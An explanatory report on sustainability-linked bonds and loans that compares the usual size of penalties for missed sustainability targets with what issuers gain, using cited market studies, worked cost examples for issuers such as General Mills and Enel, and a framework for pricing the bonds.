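# Penalty sizes in sustainability-linked bonds and loans compared with what issuers gain

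## How sustainability-linked bonds and loans tie interest to targets

A sustainability-linked bond or loan is ordinary debt, except that the interest cost depends on whether the borrower meets a target it has named, such as a cut in its greenhouse gas emissions by a certain year. The borrower may spend the money on anything. The issuer of a green bond, by contrast, must spend the money on environmental projects, but its interest does not depend on how the company as a whole performs.

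The change in interest is small, customarily about 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) a year on a bond and 2.5 to 10 on a loan. The borrower may benefit as soon as it promises to meet a target, through a lower initial rate, a better reputation, or investors who would not otherwise have lent. If these benefits are worth more than the extra interest, a company can gain overall by making the promise and then failing to keep it.

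Sustainability-linked bonds date from late 2019, when the Italian energy company Enel issued a series of bonds whose interest rate depended on its performance against sustainability goals, as Dulieu, Keats and colleagues recount in *ICMA's Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles align with ENEL issuance* (2020). The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body for the bond market, published principles for such bonds in 2020, a year after its loan-market counterparts published theirs for loans. Issuance of the bonds fell from $39 billion in 2024 to $30 billion in 2025 (up to 8 December), or 3% of all sustainable bonds, according to ICMA's *Quarterly Report Q1 2026* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it was 65.6% lower than a year before, while issuance of all labelled bonds fell by only 5.8%, according to the World Bank's *Labeled Sustainable Bonds* (2026). The loan market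 is far larger. The Loan Market Association (LMA), the trade body for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, counted $463 billion of sustainability-linked loans worldwide in 2024, about 73% of all sustainable loans. For 2025, ISS-Corporate's *Sustainable Finance Market Highlights* (2026) gives a share of about 40%, using figures from the data provider Environmental Finance. The two shares come from different counts, so the gap between them is poor evidence of how far sustainability-linked lending fell.

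### The terms of ordinary debt

When a company sells a bond, it borrows a sum from investors, the principal, and repays it on a fixed date, the bond's maturity. Until then it pays interest, the coupon, which is usually a fixed percentage of the principal each year. Investors can resell the bond at a different price, so a buyer's return, called the yield, can differ from the coupon. The yield rises when the price falls. If a bond with a principal of $100 and a 4% coupon sells for $98 with one year left, the buyer receives $104 a year later, a yield of about 6.1%.

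A company's credit spread is the gap between the yield on its bond and the yield on a very safe bond, usually a government's, with the same currency and a similar maturity. Investors demand it mainly because the company might not repay. If the company's bond yields 4.5% and the government's yields 3%, the spread is 1.5 percentage points, or 150 basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, which is $100,000 a year on $1 billion of debt.

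Bank loans usually carry a floating rate. The borrower pays a benchmark rate, which moves with central bank policy, plus a margin set in the contract. The margin is roughly the loan equivalent of a bond's credit spread. Some loans are term loans, which the company draws and then repays on a schedule. Others are revolving credit facilities, which let the company draw, repay and redraw money up to a limit until the agreement expires. The company pays the margin only on what it has drawn, and a smaller fee on the rest. Either kind can be a linked loan under the LMA's *Guidance on Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025). However, many companies keep a revolving facility as a reserve and rarely use it, and a facility with nothing drawn has very little interest to adjust.

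### The life of a linked bond

The issuer first chooses a key performance indicator (KPI). ICMA's voluntary *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles* (2024) call for an indicator that is material to the company's core business, within management's control, measurable by a consistent method and externally verifiable. If the company has not reported the indicator before, it should provide at least three years of verified past values where possible. Office paper use, for example, would not be a material indicator for an airline, even if it were measured accurately.

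The issuer then sets a target, which is a level of the indicator to reach by a given date. ICMA wants the target to go beyond "business as usual", and the issuer should justify it by some combination of its own record, its peers' performance and the relevant science. ICMA also describes the target as the ambition the issuer is ready to commit to and therefore considers realistic. Management knows its own investment plans better than any investor does, so it is well placed to pick a level it already expects to reach. The main check before the sale is a second party opinion, an outside reviewer's report on whether the indicator is relevant and the target ambitious. ICMA recommends this opinion but does not require it. Slaughter and May's *A Borrower's Guide to Sustainability-Linked Loan Terms* (2023) reports that bond investors typically get one.

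The issuer then sells the bond. The bond's legal terms define the indicator, the target, the method of calculation and the possible change in interest. They may also include a clause that lets the issuer recalculate the baseline or restate the target after exceptional events, such as a large acquisition or a drastic change in regulation. The coupon stays the same for some years after the sale, while the issuer publishes its progress, at least annually if it follows the principles.

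For example, a company might sell an eight-year bond in January 2027 with a yearly coupon and an emissions target for the end of 2030.

- On 31 December 2030, the target observation date, the company's performance either meets the target or does not.
- Over the next few months the company works out the figure and an independent reviewer, often an auditor, verifies it. ICMA treats this verification as a necessary element of a linked bond, unlike the opinion before the sale.
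- By a date in the contract, say April 2031, the company publishes the result and notifies the trustee, the institution that acts for the bondholders.
- If the company has met the target, the coupon stays where it was. If it has missed, the step-up starts to accrue with the next interest period, in January 2032, and investors receive the first larger coupon in January 2033.
- The company repays the bond in January 2035, having paid the higher coupon in three years out of eight.

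In this example, the first extra payment comes two years after the miss, when most of the bond's life is over. Slaughter and May found that bonds often test the target only once in their whole term. A company that misses in 2030 and catches up in 2031 would therefore normally keep paying the step-up.

GlobalCapital's *Rigour is route for SLB market to survive huge wave* (2025) reports that the Italian utility A2A and the car rental company Europcar have both had to pay step-ups after missing targets. A higher coupon is the most common consequence of a miss. In some bonds, a miss may instead trigger redemption rights, that is, repayment ahead of schedule, according to Slaughter and May's *2025 updates to the Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025).

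### The life of a linked loan

A linked loan starts with the same two choices, but the borrower negotiates them with its banks. One bank often acts as "sustainability coordinator", helping the borrower choose indicators and targets and answer the other lenders' questions. Lenders usually know a borrower better than bond investors do, so borrowers seldom get an outside opinion before signing. Slaughter and May reported in 2023 that emissions were the most common indicator and that loans with two or three indicators had become more common than loans with one.

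Loan targets are tested far more often than bond targets. The LMA's *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025), published jointly with its sister associations for Asia-Pacific (the APLMA) and the United States (the LSTA), call for a separate target for each indicator in each year of the loan, unless the borrower has a strong reason for a different timetable. Every year, typically 120 to 180 days after the end of its financial year, the borrower reports to the lenders on each target and attaches a verification report. The margin ratchet then usually lowers the margin if the borrower has met the target and raises it if the borrower has missed. Some contracts also have a neutral bracket for middling results, which leave the margin unchanged. If there are several indicators, the contract must also specify what happens to the margin when the borrower meets some targets and misses others.

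A linked loan can therefore reward success, which the standard bond step-up never does. It need not punish failure to the same degree. Under the LMA's guidance, a borrower that misses its target should lose any reduction it had earned, or a premium "may" apply instead. On that wording, a loan would still qualify if its margin could fall below its starting level but never rise above it. A borrower can also reverse the effect of a miss at the next annual test, whereas a bond issuer usually pays its step-up until maturity.

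With both instruments, bondholders and lenders awkwardly earn more interest when the borrower misses its targets. Clifford Chance's *Sustainability Linked Bonds making sense of SLBs KPIs and SPTs* (2020) describes how some loans avoid this by making the borrower pay the premium into an account that it may use only for its own environmental, social or governance spending. The lenders then gain nothing from a miss, but the borrower keeps the money. If it would have spent as much on those purposes anyway, the penalty costs it almost nothing.

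Loan terms are easier to reopen as well. Slaughter and May found that most linked loans contain a clause that lets the parties renegotiate indicators and targets after an event such as a merger. Under the LMA's 2023 template, lenders could remove the sustainability label if those talks failed. A borrower and its banks can also sign a loan that includes the ratchet but no targets. Under the 2025 guidance, they cannot call this a linked loan until they have agreed the targets, which they should do within 12 months.

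Bonds and loans also differ in disclosure, which can affect reputation. ICMA asks bond issuers to publish the verified result. The LMA prefers publication but allows a borrower to share its results with the lenders alone, so the public may never learn of a missed loan target.

### What the principles require of the adjustment

Both sets of principles are voluntary. They govern the use of the label, and a borrower that departs from them risks losing the right to use it, or being accused of greenwashing if it keeps using it.

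ICMA recommends that the change in a bond's terms be "commensurate and meaningful" relative to the bond's original financial characteristics, but it gives no figure, formula or minimum. Issuers with coupons of 2% and 9% could both offer a step-up of 25 basis points and call it meaningful, although that is 12.5% of the first issuer's coupon and only about 2.8% of the second's.

The LMA's loan principles don't include even that recommendation. They require that a loan's "financial and/or structural characteristics" can vary with performance, give the margin as the most common example, and leave the amount to the parties. The law firm CMS confirms that the principles do not specify the incentives a contract should contain. By contrast, the March 2025 revision, which separated what borrowers "shall" do from what they "should" do, put ambitious targets, annual reporting and outside verification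 under "shall". The same revision added the word "structural", but Slaughter and May knew of no British or European loan in which missing a target changed anything except the margin.

Later updates have focused on other matters. The LMA revised its template clauses in August 2026 but left their core structure unchanged, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sustainability-linked loans provisions updated by the LMA* (2026). The LMA also updated its guidance on 3 November 2026, and its *Sustainable Lending* page highlights only one addition on linked loans, a question about which indicators suit a loan for decarbonisation.

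One reason ICMA sets no size for the adjustment may be that it never meant the adjustment to be the only incentive. Cuatrecasas' *ICMA and the Executive Committee of the Principles update the Guidance Handbook* says the handbook for the bond principles presents the adjustment as a tangible incentive or penalty, on top of the damage a missed target does to an issuer's reputation and credibility. If reputation is the main incentive, a small penalty is less of a defect. But the UK Financial Conduct Authority's 2023 review of linked loans called the margin adjustments "de minimis" and the incentives weak. Custom seems to set the amounts instead. Slaughter and May observed the same year that the usual loan adjustment had stayed the same while interest rates and loan pricing rose.

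## How large the penalties are and what they cost

Neither set of principles fixes an amount, so penalty sizes can only be learned from actual contracts. By far the most common penalty on bonds is 25 basis points a year. Loan adjustments are smaller and less uniform, and their cost depends on how much of the loan the borrower has drawn.

### Step-ups on bonds

*Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) covers 722 bonds that Bloomberg classes as sustainability-linked. Issuers sold them between 2018 and March 2024 for a total of $273 billion. In 427 of them, the penalty for a missed target is a plain coupon step-up, and the sizes were as follows.

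| Step-up | Number of bonds | Amount issued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 25 bp | 120 | $26.0 billion |
| Exactly 25 bp | 220 | $131.8 billion |
| More than 25 bp | 76 | $39.5 billion |
| Unknown | 11 | $1 billion |

Just over half of the bonds, and about two thirds by value, have a step-up of exactly 25 basis points. Bonds with smaller step-ups also tend to be smaller, averaging about $217 million, compared with roughly $600 million for those at 25 basis points.

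Among the rest of the 722 bonds, 86 require the issuer to make a single cash payment after a miss or redeem the bond at a higher price. In another 68, the coupon can rise or fall, often with the company's score from an agency that rates environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Another 62 require the issuer to give money to charity or buy carbon offsets after a miss, so investors receive nothing. Only eight lower the coupon if the issuer meets its target but don't raise it after a miss.

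Newer counts give similar results. ABN AMRO's *Sustainability-linked bond market at a crossroads* (2025) covers 48 outstanding euro bonds from investment-grade issuers, which are companies and governments that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The step-up was typically 25 basis points for each target and ranged from 20 to 50. In *Sustainability-Linked Bonds Have Long Road to Drive Impact*, written for the research firm BloombergNEF, Godemer examined the largest bonds, which together make up half the market. Their average step-up was 25 basis points, and only 21 of them had a step-up of 40 or more.

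Of the 416 bond step-ups whose size Feldhütter and colleagues could establish, 340 were 25 basis points or less, so 25 is closer to the top of the usual range than to the bottom. Market participants sometimes describe larger penalties than this count supports. In Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s ESG Loans Charge Corporate America Little for Missed Goals* (2021), unnamed experts gave a typical range of 25 basis points to a full percentage point.

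### Where the 25 basis points came from

The 25-basis-point penalty goes back to Enel's first linked bond, of September 2019, which raised $1.5 billion for five years at 2.650%. The Diplomat Bucharest's *Enel places 1.5 billion USD bond on the US market* (2019) reports that the penalty applied if Enel missed its target for the end of 2021. The target was a 55% share of renewables in its generating capacity. S&P Global described the bond as the first with a step-up based on an environmental target. Enel used the same step-up in October 2020 on a bond sold at a yield of only 1.038% (Enel, 2020). The step-up equalled about 9% of the first bond's yield and 24% of the second's.

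Other issuers then copied the 25-basis-point figure. In Euromoney's *Will complacent SLB structures wreck the market?*, Gordon Kingsley of the bank Crédit Agricole CIB said it was standard because "everyone followed the original Enel format". Djellil Bouzidi, an academic who worked on Chile's 2022 sustainability-linked bond, told the magazine that a European company's climate team could not explain its planned step-up. The company's banker had told the team that 25 basis points was a constant and not open to question. Bouzidi had also trained bankers who sold these bonds every day but did not know where the figure came from.

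Peter Borgesi of Société Générale explained the same convention more sympathetically. The penalty is supposed to be material to each issuer, but there is no agreed test of materiality, so the market uses a number that Borgesi called arbitrary but that both issuers and investors accept. ABN AMRO also found no clear rationale for the number and cited the OECD's suggestion that the convention may simply reflect an immature market.

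Issuers with strong and weak credit face the same step-up because nobody derived it from an issuer's risk or borrowing costs, so it doesn't change when those do. Euromoney gives the example of the clothing retailer H&M, which sold a €500 million sustainability-linked bond in 2021. The 25-basis-point step-up was as large as H&M's entire spread over the benchmark at the time. H&M's funding costs later rose so much that the same step-up would have been only a fraction of the spread on new debt.

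The two main proposals scale the step-up to the issuer's credit rating or to the bond's coupon. Kingsley suggested perhaps 15 basis points for a single-A issuer, which is comfortably investment grade, and 35 to 75 for a double-B issuer, which is just below investment grade. Bouzidi once favoured using ratings too but now thinks they are too complicated and prefers a tenth of the coupon, which gives 50 basis points on a 5% coupon and 70 on a 7% one. Alexei Remizov of HSBC described a similar discussion with companies whose ten-year borrowing costs had risen from 3% to 5%. Keeping the step-up at the same share of the coupon would raise it from 25 basis points to about 42.

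Under Bouzidi's rule, Enel's penalty in 2019 would have been 26.5 basis points. The 75 bonds that Feldhütter and colleagues used to study prices had an average coupon of 2.29%, for which the rule gives 23 basis points. By that measure, a penalty of 25 basis points was reasonable when interest rates were very low, but it stayed at 25 when coupons rose.

Bankers who defended the convention had practical reasons. Anne van Riel of BNP Paribas pointed out that issuers can always sell an ordinary or green bond instead, which makes it hard to persuade them to accept a larger step-up. Adrian Guzzoni of Citi noted that many of these bonds last ten years and that nobody knows where rates will be halfway through. Two others thought that issuers cared more about being seen to miss a target than about the size of the penalty. Borgesi made the strongest point, that the same penalty in money may matter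 just as much to an issuer with an 8% coupon as to one with a 2% coupon. H&M's step-up, for example, would have cost €1.25 million a year both before and after its spread widened.

Borgesi's point exposes a weakness in both proposals, which keep the penalty noticeable beside the issuer's other interest costs but do not relate it to the cost of reaching the target. A cement maker and a supermarket chain with the same rating and coupon would get the same step-up, although cutting emissions by a fifth is probably far more expensive for the cement maker. Chile, which had issued four linked bonds by the time of Euromoney's article, adjusted the penalty for how long it would apply. Each bond has a different annual step-up, higher where fewer years remain after the test, so that the total present value of the penalties is similar across the bonds.

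### What a missed target costs on a bond

The number of years matters as much as the rate. For a single target, the most an issuer can have to pay is:

maximum penalty = principal × step-up × years remaining after the trigger

The trigger is the date the higher coupon starts to accrue. If a bond has several targets, each with its own step-up, the maximum penalty is the sum of the penalties for missing each target.

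Feldhütter and colleagues use a bond from the American food company General Mills as their typical case. The company borrowed $500 million for ten years on 14 October 2021, at an annual coupon of 2.25% paid in two equal instalments. Its target was to cut emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys by 21% between 2020 and May 2025. If it missed, the coupon would rise by 25 basis points from 14 April 2026 until the bond matured five and a half years later, in October 2031.

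- The extra interest is $500 million × 0.25% = $1.25 million a year.
- Over the remaining life it is $1.25 million × 5.5 = about $6.9 million, or 1.4% of the principal.

The formula doesn't account for the delay before the extra payments begin. General Mills would make the first half-yearly one, of $625,000, five years after the sale. Discounted at the bond's coupon rate, the extra payments together were worth about $5.8 million on the day the company received the $500 million.

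Wilkinson, O'Grady and colleagues (2021) observed in *ESG Margin Ratchet* that the single test on a bond usually falls about halfway to maturity. A step-up of 25 basis points therefore costs the issuer about half that much per year, averaged over the bond's life. The time-weighted step-up is the step-up multiplied by the share of the bond's life over which it can apply. For General Mills it is 25 × 5.5 ÷ 10, or 13.75 basis points.

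Some penalties that look unusually large apply, or seem to apply, only once. In January 2022 the Swiss building materials company Holcim sold sustainability-linked bonds in two parts, with penalties of 37.5 basis points on the shorter and 75 on the longer. But Commerzbank's *Holcim issues the first Sustainability-Linked Bond in the Swiss franc market* (2022) describes the penalty as a premium payment to investors, which suggests a single payout rather than a yearly addition to the coupon. In June 2025 Slovenia sold a €1 billion ten-year bond whose coupon rises by 50 basis points if the country cuts its emissions by too little by 2030, and falls by 50 if it cuts them by much more than required. According to IEEFA's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, the change applies only to the last coupon, in 2035. With yearly coupons, Slovenia would pay or save €5 million in total.

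| Bond | Stated penalty | Applies for | Maximum penalty, share of principal | Time-weighted step-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Mills, 2021, 10 years | 25 bp a year | 5.5 years | 1.4% | 13.75 bp |
| Enel, 2019, 5 years | 25 bp a year | about 2.5 years at most | 0.6% | 12.5 bp |
| Holcim, 2022, 10-year part | 75 bp | one payment | 0.75% | 7.5 bp |
| Slovenia, 2025, 10 years | 50 bp | last coupon only | 0.5% | 5 bp |

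(Enel's two and a half years assume that the auditor reported on the 2021 figures in early 2022.) The two bonds with the largest stated penalties have the smallest ones once you count how long each penalty applies, so comparing only the announced basis points would rank them the wrong way round.

Slovenia's bond is also unusual because its coupon can fall. Kingsley told Euromoney that some investors cannot hold a bond that might pay less than its initial coupon, which helps explain why so few issuers offer such bonds.

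These sums are small compared with the interest that large companies already pay. General Mills also had a $1 billion sustainability-linked loan with a maximum penalty of 10 basis points, or $1 million a year, according to Feldhütter and colleagues. Missing the targets on both the bond and the loan would cost the company $2.25 million a year, or 0.52% of its 2021 interest expense of $430.9 million.

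The size of the loan makes little difference to that conclusion. In April 2021 General Mills itself announced a linked credit line of $2.7 billion. If the company had drawn all of it and the same 10 basis points applied, the yearly total would be $3.95 million, still less than 1% of its 2021 interest expense.

Enel has had to pay a penalty of the same order of magnitude. In April 2024 a missed emissions target raised the coupons on ten of its bonds by 25 basis points. IEEFA puts the bonds' total value at €10 billion, which makes the extra interest €25 million a year. Feldhütter and colleagues calculate that this was 0.44% of Enel's total interest expense.

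They conclude that current penalties are too small to affect a company materially, but they call their evidence anecdotal, and it covers only two companies. The percentages are low partly because the penalty applied to only some of each company's debt. If a company paid 4% on all its borrowing and had a 25-basis-point step-up on every bond and loan, missing all its targets would raise its interest bill by 6.25%. A step-up of the usual size could therefore become noticeable if an issuer attached it to all its debt.

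Godemer found that the ten issuers with the most at stake would together owe more than $1 billion if they missed their targets, an average of over $100 million each. This total reflects large debts more than steep penalties. A penalty of 25 basis points a year for four years comes to 1% of principal, so $1 billion in penalties would correspond to about $100 billion of bonds.

All these figures are upper limits. Godemer reports that some issuers have capped their penalties and that about 70% of linked bonds are callable, which means the issuer may repay them early. An issuer could do so before the higher coupon starts, but it would then have to borrow elsewhere at the market rate. Wilkinson and colleagues mention bonds that charge the penalty as a premium on early redemption as well as at maturity, which makes early repayment less useful for avoiding the penalty.

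### Margin ratchets on loans

Loan adjustments are smaller, especially for borrowers with good credit. The FCA's *Review of the Sustainability-Linked Loans (SLL) Market* (2023) put the increase after a missed target at about 2.5 basis points for investment-grade borrowers, with a cap of around 5. The review was based on talks with banks and other participants in the UK market.

American contracts from the same period were similar. Bloomberg examined 77 linked credit lines and term loans arranged in the US between 2018 and 2021. In about 40% of them, the margin could rise or fall by 5 basis points. The manufacturer Jabil's margin could move by 4 basis points either way, according to BloombergQuint's *U.S. Sustainability-Linked Loans Are 292% More Than All of 2020* (2021). Only two borrowers in Bloomberg's analysis, the telecoms company Millicom and the shipping company Diana, had adjustments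 as large as 10 basis points.

More than a quarter of the 77 offered a discount of one basis point and no penalty. Nearly all of these borrowers were real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and pass most of the income to shareholders. One was American Campus Communities, the largest owner of student apartments in the US, which announced a $1 billion linked credit line in May 2021. If it met all its goals, it would save $100 a year for every $1 million it had drawn. It had already met two of them, on board and workforce diversity, by the end of 2020. The company said the terms came from the lenders and that it was an early adopter. A lawyer who arranges such loans thought many of the trusts had reused a formula the banks had already approved, much as bond issuers did with Enel's 25 basis points.

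The evidence is less consistent for leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt or a weak credit rating.

- Wilkinson and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Baker McKenzie, reported in November 2021 that each step of the ratchet on European leveraged loans was worth between 5 and 15 basis points.
- Reorg (2023), a provider of credit research, read the agreements for European leveraged loans signed in 2022 and found that the total adjustment had settled at between 7.5 and 10 basis points either way.
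- The FCA reported increases of 25 to 30 for lower-rated and leveraged borrowers in 2023.

The FCA's figure may come from loans with several steps, since three steps of 10 basis points would add up to it. Reorg's figure is the better guide to an ordinary deal because Reorg worked from the contracts, though it warned that few loans came to market in 2022, so its statistics were easily distorted.

Even 10 basis points is modest compared with the other adjustments in these loans. Most leveraged loans have a ratchet that lowers the margin as the borrower reduces its debt relative to its earnings, and Wilkinson and colleagues put each step at 10 to 50 basis points. They suggested that the sustainability ratchet was smaller because it was new and neither side wanted to risk much on untested terms. That explanation has become less convincing, because the FCA saw no increase in the adjustments between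 the market's beginnings and 2023. In *The sustainability-linked loans market* (2025), the FCA reported that banks had become stricter about targets and had even removed the label from some loans, but it still called the margin adjustments "de minimis" and gave no new range.

Bloomberg's interviews with bankers suggest a more durable reason. Banks often lose money on credit lines, which they offer to win more profitable business from the same client. They cannot afford a large discount on them, and a large penalty might drive the client to another bank.

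#### One-way and two-way ratchets

Early linked loans mostly offered a discount for meeting targets but no penalty for missing them, according to *Responsible Capital*, Norton Rose Fulbright's review of more than 50 ESG loans on which the law firm had advised. By November 2022, practice had come to differ by region. Eleven of the 13 European linked loans in the review had a two-way ratchet, which could raise or lower the margin, while 17 of the 25 in Asia-Pacific could only lower it. Reorg found only one discount-only ratchet among the European leveraged loans of 2022.

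A borrower that misses its target loses the difference between the margin it then pays and the margin it would have paid if it had met the target. If the margin can move by 5 basis points either way, the difference is 10 basis points, or $1 million a year on $1 billion of drawn debt. With a discount of 5 basis points and no penalty, the difference is 5. A discount-only ratchet can therefore still give the borrower an incentive to meet the target, but only half as much as a two-way ratchet of the same stated size. For American Campus Communities, the difference was 1 basis point, or at most $100,000 a year if the whole line was drawn.

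Norton Rose Fulbright also found that adjustments varied more widely in two-way ratchets than in discount-only ones. It guessed that lenders will allow a larger discount if they can also charge more when the borrower misses its targets. If so, two-way ratchets strengthen the borrower's incentive by both enlarging the discount and adding a penalty, although the firm still described the usual adjustment as a few basis points.

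#### How several indicators share the total

Loans with more than one indicator usually divide a fixed total between them. Reorg found between one and four indicators per loan, most often three, and in most loans the borrower earned part of the discount for each one it achieved. A total of 7.5 basis points divided equally among three indicators leaves 2.5 for each. ETF Trends reported a similar figure from the data company 9fin, which found penalties and rewards as small as 2.5 basis points per target across $15 billion of linked loans. On a €500 million term loan, a borrower that made, say, a year's progress in cutting emissions across the whole company would save 2.5 basis points, or €125,000 a year.

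Some loans use a threshold instead. Wilkinson and colleagues describe contracts in which the margin falls if the borrower meets an agreed number of targets, stays the same if it meets only one, and rises if it meets none. If there are three targets and the agreed number is two, the borrower can ignore the hardest one and still get the full discount.

The penalties for missing each target on a bond tend to add up. In an example from Wilkinson and colleagues, a bond has three targets that each carry a penalty of 15 basis points, so an issuer that misses all three pays 45 basis points more. Adding a target to such a bond raises the maximum penalty, while adding one to a loan with a fixed total reduces the share for each target. The FCA found in 2025 that lenders and borrowers had moved from many loosely related targets to two or three central ones, which leaves more of the total for each.

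Many loans also raise the margin if the borrower fails to deliver its sustainability documents. Reorg found such a clause in 62% of the 2022 loans, down from 74% the year before. Without one, a borrower that expected to miss a target might prefer to report nothing. Even with the clause, failing to report was never a default, so the lenders could not demand early repayment because of it.

### Credit lines with little drawn

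Kim, Kumar and colleagues found in *ESG Lending* (2021) that most linked loans are revolving credit facilities, and the FCA says that linked loans in the UK often take this form. The margin on these facilities applies only to the money drawn.

If a missed target raises the margin on a $1 billion facility by 5 basis points, the penalty is $500,000 a year when the company has drawn the full amount. If it has drawn 20%, the penalty is 5 basis points on $200 million, or $100,000 a year. If it has drawn nothing, it pays no margin and so no penalty.

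The commitment fee, charged on the unused part, can make up some of the difference. Reorg says that lenders typically set it as a percentage of the margin, so it moves a little when the margin does. Other contracts adjust it directly. Enel's 2019 credit line with the bank UniCredit adjusted both the interest on drawn money and the fee on the rest, according to Enel's announcement. Eye on ESG's *US Interest in Sustainability-Linked Loans on the Rise* (2021) reports that the General Mills facility also adjusts both. But the amounts are very small, ranging from 0 to 1 basis point on unused money in the American loans that Bloomberg examined.

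| Share of the $1 billion drawn | Yearly penalty, margin only (5 bp) | Yearly penalty if the fee also rises by 1 bp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| 20% | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| 0% | $0 | $100,000 |

Every figure in the table is small for a company that can borrow $1 billion, and those in the lower rows would be negligible. The smaller ratchets amount to even less. American Campus Communities, with 20% of its credit line drawn, would have saved $20,000 a year by meeting all its goals. A borrower also has to pay for measuring and verifying its results, and the FCA reported in 2023 that the cost of setting up a linked loan, including negotiation and legal advice, may outweigh the saving on the margin.

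The ratchet gives the borrower a stronger incentive when it also covers a term loan, because the borrower draws that money and owes interest on it until repayment. Reorg found that the great majority of European leveraged loans in 2022 applied the ratchet to every facility. It considered the incentive much weaker in the few that applied it only to the revolving facility.

The gap between bond and loan penalties is therefore wider in dollars than in basis points. After a missed target, the usual step-up on a $1 billion bond costs the issuer $2.5 million a year until the bond matures. A 5-basis-point penalty on a $1 billion credit line that is 20% drawn costs the borrower between $100,000 and $180,000 a year, and it may end after the next annual test.

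## How investors price a sustainability-linked bond

Even investors who care nothing about sustainability should accept a lower yield on a sustainability-linked bond than on an ordinary one. If a company sells two bonds with the same coupon and maturity, and only one has a step-up, the holder of that bond receives at least as much at every date, and more if the company misses its target. Buyers pay for this possibility with a higher price or, when the company sells the bond at about face value, by accepting a lower initial coupon.

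Some investors may also accept a lower return because they like the label. The yield discount, which is how much lower a linked bond's yield is than that of a comparable ordinary bond from the same issuer, therefore has two parts:

yield discount = expected penalty + label discount

The expected penalty is the value of the extra coupons, allowing for the chance that they are never paid. The label discount is the return that investors give up for the sustainability label alone. Only the label discount is a net gain to the issuer, because investors who accept a lower yield for the expected penalty get the possibility of extra coupons in return.

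### What the extra coupons are worth

Lefournier (2023), in *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, derives a simple rule for the size of the expected penalty:

expected penalty ≈ chance of a miss × step-up × share of the bond's life with the higher coupon

The product of the last two terms is the time-weighted step-up. For a seven-year bond with a step-up of 25 basis points payable in the last three years, it is 25 × 3 ÷ 7, or 10.7 basis points. Estimates of the average chance of a missed target, discussed below, range from 14% to 39%, which makes the expected penalty about 1.5 to 4.2 basis points. Adding a label discount of 1 to 2 basis points gives a fair yield discount of roughly 2.5 to 6 basis points.

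If the bond raised $500 million, the expected penalty would lower the company's interest by between $75,000 and $209,000 a year. Over seven years, the company would save $525,000 to $1.46 million, which equals the chance of a miss multiplied by the maximum penalty of $3.75 million. At a fair price, the step-up therefore costs the issuer nothing on average. With a 39% chance of a miss, the company would pay 4.2 basis points a year less than on an ordinary bond if it met the target, and about 6.5 more if it missed.

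The rule slightly overstates the discount because it doesn't account for the delay before investors receive the extra coupons. If the company's ordinary bonds yield 4%, Lefournier's exact formula gives 9.9 basis points, compared with 10.7 under the rule. An issuer's right to repay early reduces the value further.

In 2021, the Spanish energy company Repsol sold a bond much like this one, maturing in July 2029. According to LGT Wealth Management's *Market View*, the coupon rose from 0.375% to 0.625% in July 2026 after an assessment of the company's targets, so the step-up will apply for the bond's last three years.

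### The price floor and the price ceiling

Nobody can observe the chance of a miss, so nobody can say exactly what a linked bond should cost. It is easier to say what it should cost at least and at most. Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, define two limits:

- The floor is the price of an ordinary bond with the same coupon. This is what the linked bond would be worth if the issuer were certain to meet its target.
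- The ceiling is the price of the same bond with the penalty certain.

An investor could reproduce the payments behind the ceiling with ordinary bonds by buying one that pays the higher coupon from the start and selling the extra coupons due before the step-up date. The limits therefore don't depend on any theory of how companies behave. In practice, though, someone has to estimate the prices of those ordinary bonds, and different methods give different estimates.

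If the seven-year bond has a 4% coupon and the company's ordinary bonds also yield 4%, the prices per $100 of principal are as follows.

| Case | Yield discount | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain to meet the target, no label discount (floor) | 0 | $100.00 |
| 14% chance of a miss, label discount of 1 bp | 2.5 bp | $100.14 |
| 39% chance of a miss, label discount of 2 bp | 6.2 bp | $100.35 |
| Certain to miss the target, no label discount (ceiling) | 10.7 bp | $100.59 |

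A buyer who pays more than $100.59 overpays even if the issuer is certain to miss its target, because the extra interest would not cover the higher price. Investors would have to give a label discount of at least 6 to 8.5 basis points, depending on the chance of a miss, to push a fairly priced bond that high. A buyer who pays less than $100 pays less than the bond would be worth without any extra coupons, and still gets the chance of receiving them.

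Berrada and colleagues turn this into a mispricing measure that is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling. If investors give no label discount, a value between 0 and 1 can be read as the market's estimate of the chance of a miss. They estimate that 36% of newly issued linked bonds are above the ceiling, which other researchers dispute.

A common mistake is to ignore this floor when comparing a linked bond's yield with an ordinary bond's. If the linked bond yields 4 basis points less, a researcher may conclude that investors are paying for sustainability, when they may only be paying for the step-up. Berrada and colleagues make this criticism of Kölbel and Lambillon's (2023) much larger estimate of 21.5 basis points.

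### What the label is worth by itself

It isn't obvious that linked bonds should have a label discount. An investor who wants to own green assets gets none from a linked bond, since the company can spend the money on anything. Investors who want to influence companies might pay extra, but only if the bond changes the company's behavior. In Berrada and colleagues' model, even investors who value a better environment pay nothing extra for the label when the penalty is too small to make the company try harder.

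Feldhütter and colleagues measured the label discount separately by using bonds whose penalty goes to charity or carbon offsets. Investors gain nothing from the expected penalty on these bonds, so any yield discount must come from the label or from a difference in how easily the bonds trade.

Their price data contain 24,349 daily observations of 75 linked bonds from 41 companies between April 2020 and March 2024. For each day, they compared a linked bond with two ordinary bonds from the same company, in the same currency and with the same priority in bankruptcy. Where possible, one matured earlier than the linked bond and the other later. They interpolated between the two ordinary bonds' credit spreads to estimate the spread of an ordinary bond with the linked bond's maturity. For example, if a company's five-year bond has a spread of 100 basis points and its eight-year bond has 130, an ordinary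 six-year bond should have about 110. A six-year linked bond with a spread of 106 would have a yield discount of 4 basis points.

Comparing bonds on the same day is the main strength of this method. Interest rates and a company's credit spread can easily move by 50 basis points in a year, which would hide a label discount of 1 or 2 basis points.

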